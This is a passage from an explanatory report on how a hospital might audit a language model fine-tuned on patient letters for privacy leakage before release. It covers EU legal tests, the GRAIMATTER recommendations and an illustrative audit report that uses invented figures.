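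For a language model, neither fixed rules nor a checker's judgement is enough alone. A checker can't judge a model by reading its parameters. Fixed rules about training settings are unreliable because GRAIMATTER, a British research project, found many settings that looked safe on one dataset and were highly unsafe on another. Rules are still useful for refusing models. If the developers trained on uncleaned letters, or cannot say which patients' letters they used, the board can reject the model without running any attacks. To approve a model, the board needs test results and people who can interpret them.

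The board should also control which tests are run. Brännvall and colleagues cite a warning by Buscemi and colleagues that a provider who chooses the tests can make a system look good by leaving some out. The hospital's board might consist of a statistician, a doctor, a data protection officer, a patient representative and an outside security tester. The developers would answer questions but not vote. The board would set the limit before anyone saw a result.

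### How secure facilities release trained models

At the 20 facilities that Jefferson and colleagues interviewed, staff relied on manual checks that were probably unfit for trained models. In 2022, Jefferson and other researchers followed up with the GRAIMATTER recommendations, in which they asked facilities to attack each model before it leaves the facility, using data the research team has never had, and not to rely on averages alone. They also described types of model that contain training records as generally unsuitable for release.

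GRAIMATTER also suggested quickly checking that a model file is orders of magnitude smaller than its training data. This check works for small statistical models, but a language model fails it before any fine-tuning. A model with nine billion parameters of two bytes each takes up 18 gigabytes. If the hospital has 400,000 patient letters of 3,000 characters each, their text takes up about 1.2 gigabytes. The model has room for all the letters, but its size doesn't show whether it has retained them.

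The SACRO-ML package puts several of the recommendations into practice. According to *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*, each facility records its own "risk appetite" in a settings file that researchers can't change. The file might set, for example, the smallest number of records allowed in one branch of a decision tree. Facilities therefore have thresholds for models, but each chooses its own, and these thresholds apply to models much simpler than the hospital's.

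Findata, Finland's authority for the secondary use of health data, asks anyone who wants to export a model to answer 28 questions about the model, its training data, its intended use and its privacy protection. Only one covers whether anyone has tested the model's resistance to attack. Brännvall and colleagues call such answers indirect evidence, because the answers inform a judgement about leakage but do not measure it. Under the EU's regulation on the European Health Data Space, the bodies that give researchers access to data must check each download request and release only non-personal data.

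Laboratories that train models jointly face the same decision every time they exchange weights. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) recommends a release-risk check before a laboratory shares a model, its performance figures or its outputs. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a certificate for each release, recording the model version, the access level, the tests and their results, and how long the approval lasts. The expiry date is the most useful part for the hospital, because approvals for tables don't normally need one.

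### The legal test in the European Union

Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024, a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data. These are the likelihood that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model and the likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident.

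The Opinion gives no number for "insignificant". The word "every" means that a low average risk is not enough to pass the test, and the hospital's auditors cannot prove that the model passes. If they test 3,000 of the 20,000 patients and expose none, as many as 20 patients could still be exposed.

As evidence, the EDPB expects reports on who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, along with the results. The tests could include membership inference and attempts to reconstruct training data. Brännvall and colleagues highlight the EDPB's warning that success against known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". Regulators may also consider how the developers trained the model, such as whether they tried to limit overfitting, but the EDPB does not treat this as conclusive. It accepts that a public model may need different testing from one that stays inside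 an organisation.

Under the draft guidelines of July 2026, a publisher whose data fail one of the three criteria must investigate further. For example, if someone can link a record to another dataset, the publisher tests the combined information against the criteria again. The combined information is anonymous if it passes, but not if it leads directly to a person.

The publisher can run this analysis in two ways. The simplified approach ignores differences between recipients and assumes that if a workable method exists, someone will be able to use it. The contextual approach considers what each recipient could do. A publisher may start with the simplified approach and switch to the contextual one if the data fail the first analysis. Switching helps the hospital only if it can identify the recipients. If it publishes the weights, it has to assume that almost anyone could be a recipient,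 so the two approaches give much the same result.

A failure of the No Inference criterion seems the hardest to dispute, because the inference already concerns an identifiable patient and relies on that patient's own data.

The guidelines require the publisher to keep records of the testing, but neither they nor the Opinion explains how to tell a good test from a weak one. Brännvall and colleagues want testers to validate their methods first on cases where the amount of leakage is known. They also note that the draft does not settle whether to assess a model's weights or its answers. A cautious hospital would assess whichever it plans to hand over, and the weights as well if it thinks they might leak.

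The hospital can still use a model that fails if it treats the model as personal data, which means having a legal basis for using it, restricting access and respecting patients' rights. It may not call the model anonymous. The EDPB also warns publishers against using the word "de-identified" for data about people who are still identifiable, so the hospital may need another way to describe its letters.

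### Weighing usefulness against risk

Under the draft guidelines, a publisher must meet the same privacy test however useful the model is. The hospital can consider usefulness when it chooses among lawful versions and levels of access. Usefulness, like risk, should be measured against a baseline, and the right one is the original model, which the hospital could use without any patient's letters.

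Suppose the hospital tests four versions of its model on 1,000 questions of the kind it built the model to answer, such as which clinic should see a patient. It also runs the inference test on 500 patients. A patient counts as exposed if the model names the correct condition with high confidence and the baseline, which uses public chatbots and health statistics, does not.

| Version | Questions answered correctly | Exposed patients, of 500 tested | Estimate for all 20,000 |
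|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no letters | 700 | 0 | Not applicable |
| Current model | 820 | 14 | 560 |
| Retrained with repeated passages removed | 805 | 4 | 160 |
| Retrained with differential privacy | 745 | 0 | Up to 120 |

Fine-tuning on the letters added 120 correct answers. Removing repeated passages keeps 105 of them and cuts the estimated number of exposed patients by 400, which is well worth the 15 lost answers. Differential privacy keeps only 45, so most of the benefit of using the letters is lost. That loss would have looked small if the hospital had compared total scores, 745 against 820. A protected version can even give worse results than using no patient data, as Xin and colleagues found with their synthetic patient descriptions.

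The last row also shows that even when a test of 500 patients finds no exposures, the upper limit is about 0.6%, or 120 patients.

Restricting access preserves all 820 correct answers but reduces the number of people who benefit from them. If forty approved researchers can do most of the valuable work inside the facility, the hospital loses little by keeping the model there. If the hospital wants the model to help every family doctor in the region, restricting access would lose nearly all of that benefit, and retraining becomes worthwhile. Each retrained version needs its own audit, since removing some patients' text can leave other patients more exposed.

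### The hospital's audit report

The report below is for the board that decides on release and for a regulator who may review it years later, when the letters no longer exist and nobody can repeat the tests. It uses the invented results from the earlier steps. The hospital should keep the full version confidential, because an intruder could learn from it which attacks work.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
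| Release assessed | Version 1, fine-tuned on letters about 20,000 patients without differential privacy. The developers asked to publish the weights or, failing that, to open an interface. |
| Testers | An outside team, following a protocol that the board approved before testing began. |
| Limit set in advance | Nothing leaves the facility unless a test of 3,000 patients exposes none. A smaller test can justify refusal but not release. |
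| Scenario | A colleague with 100 prompts who knows the target is a patient; a data broker with the weights and 5 million prompts; a journalist with 20,000 prompts who will accept any patient. The hospital has the exact versions of all attacking models on file. |
| Identification | If the model reproduced their letters, age, job and town alone would single out 100 patients in the region. |
| Inference | The model was very confident about the main condition of 25 of 500 patients and right about 24. The baseline was right about 10 of the 25. |
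| Training data | A membership attack detected 5% of patients at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The worst passage found names a patient's drug and has a 90% chance of appearing within 12 attempts. |
| Intruder test | Testers confidently gave the right diagnosis for 20 of 200 random patients and 4 of 100 decoys. |
| People outside the training data | The model can raise a suspicion of epilepsy from 10% to 30% for a resident who was never a patient. Deleting letters would not change this. |
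| Remaining uncertainty | The inference test implies between about 330 and 930 exposed patients. The intruder test is too small to show how much came from patients' own letters. No test covers future attacks. |
| Decision | Refuse the weights and the interface. Admit approved researchers to the secure facility, check everything they take out, and treat the model as personal data. Reconsider an interface after retraining without repeated passages. |
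| Date | 1 December 2026. The approval expires on 1 December 2027. |
| Events that trigger a new audit | A much stronger attacking model or a newly published attack; any retraining, including after a deletion request; a new tool or archive connected to the model; a new group of users; another table or model made from the same letters; a leak of the weights, the letters or the list of patients. |
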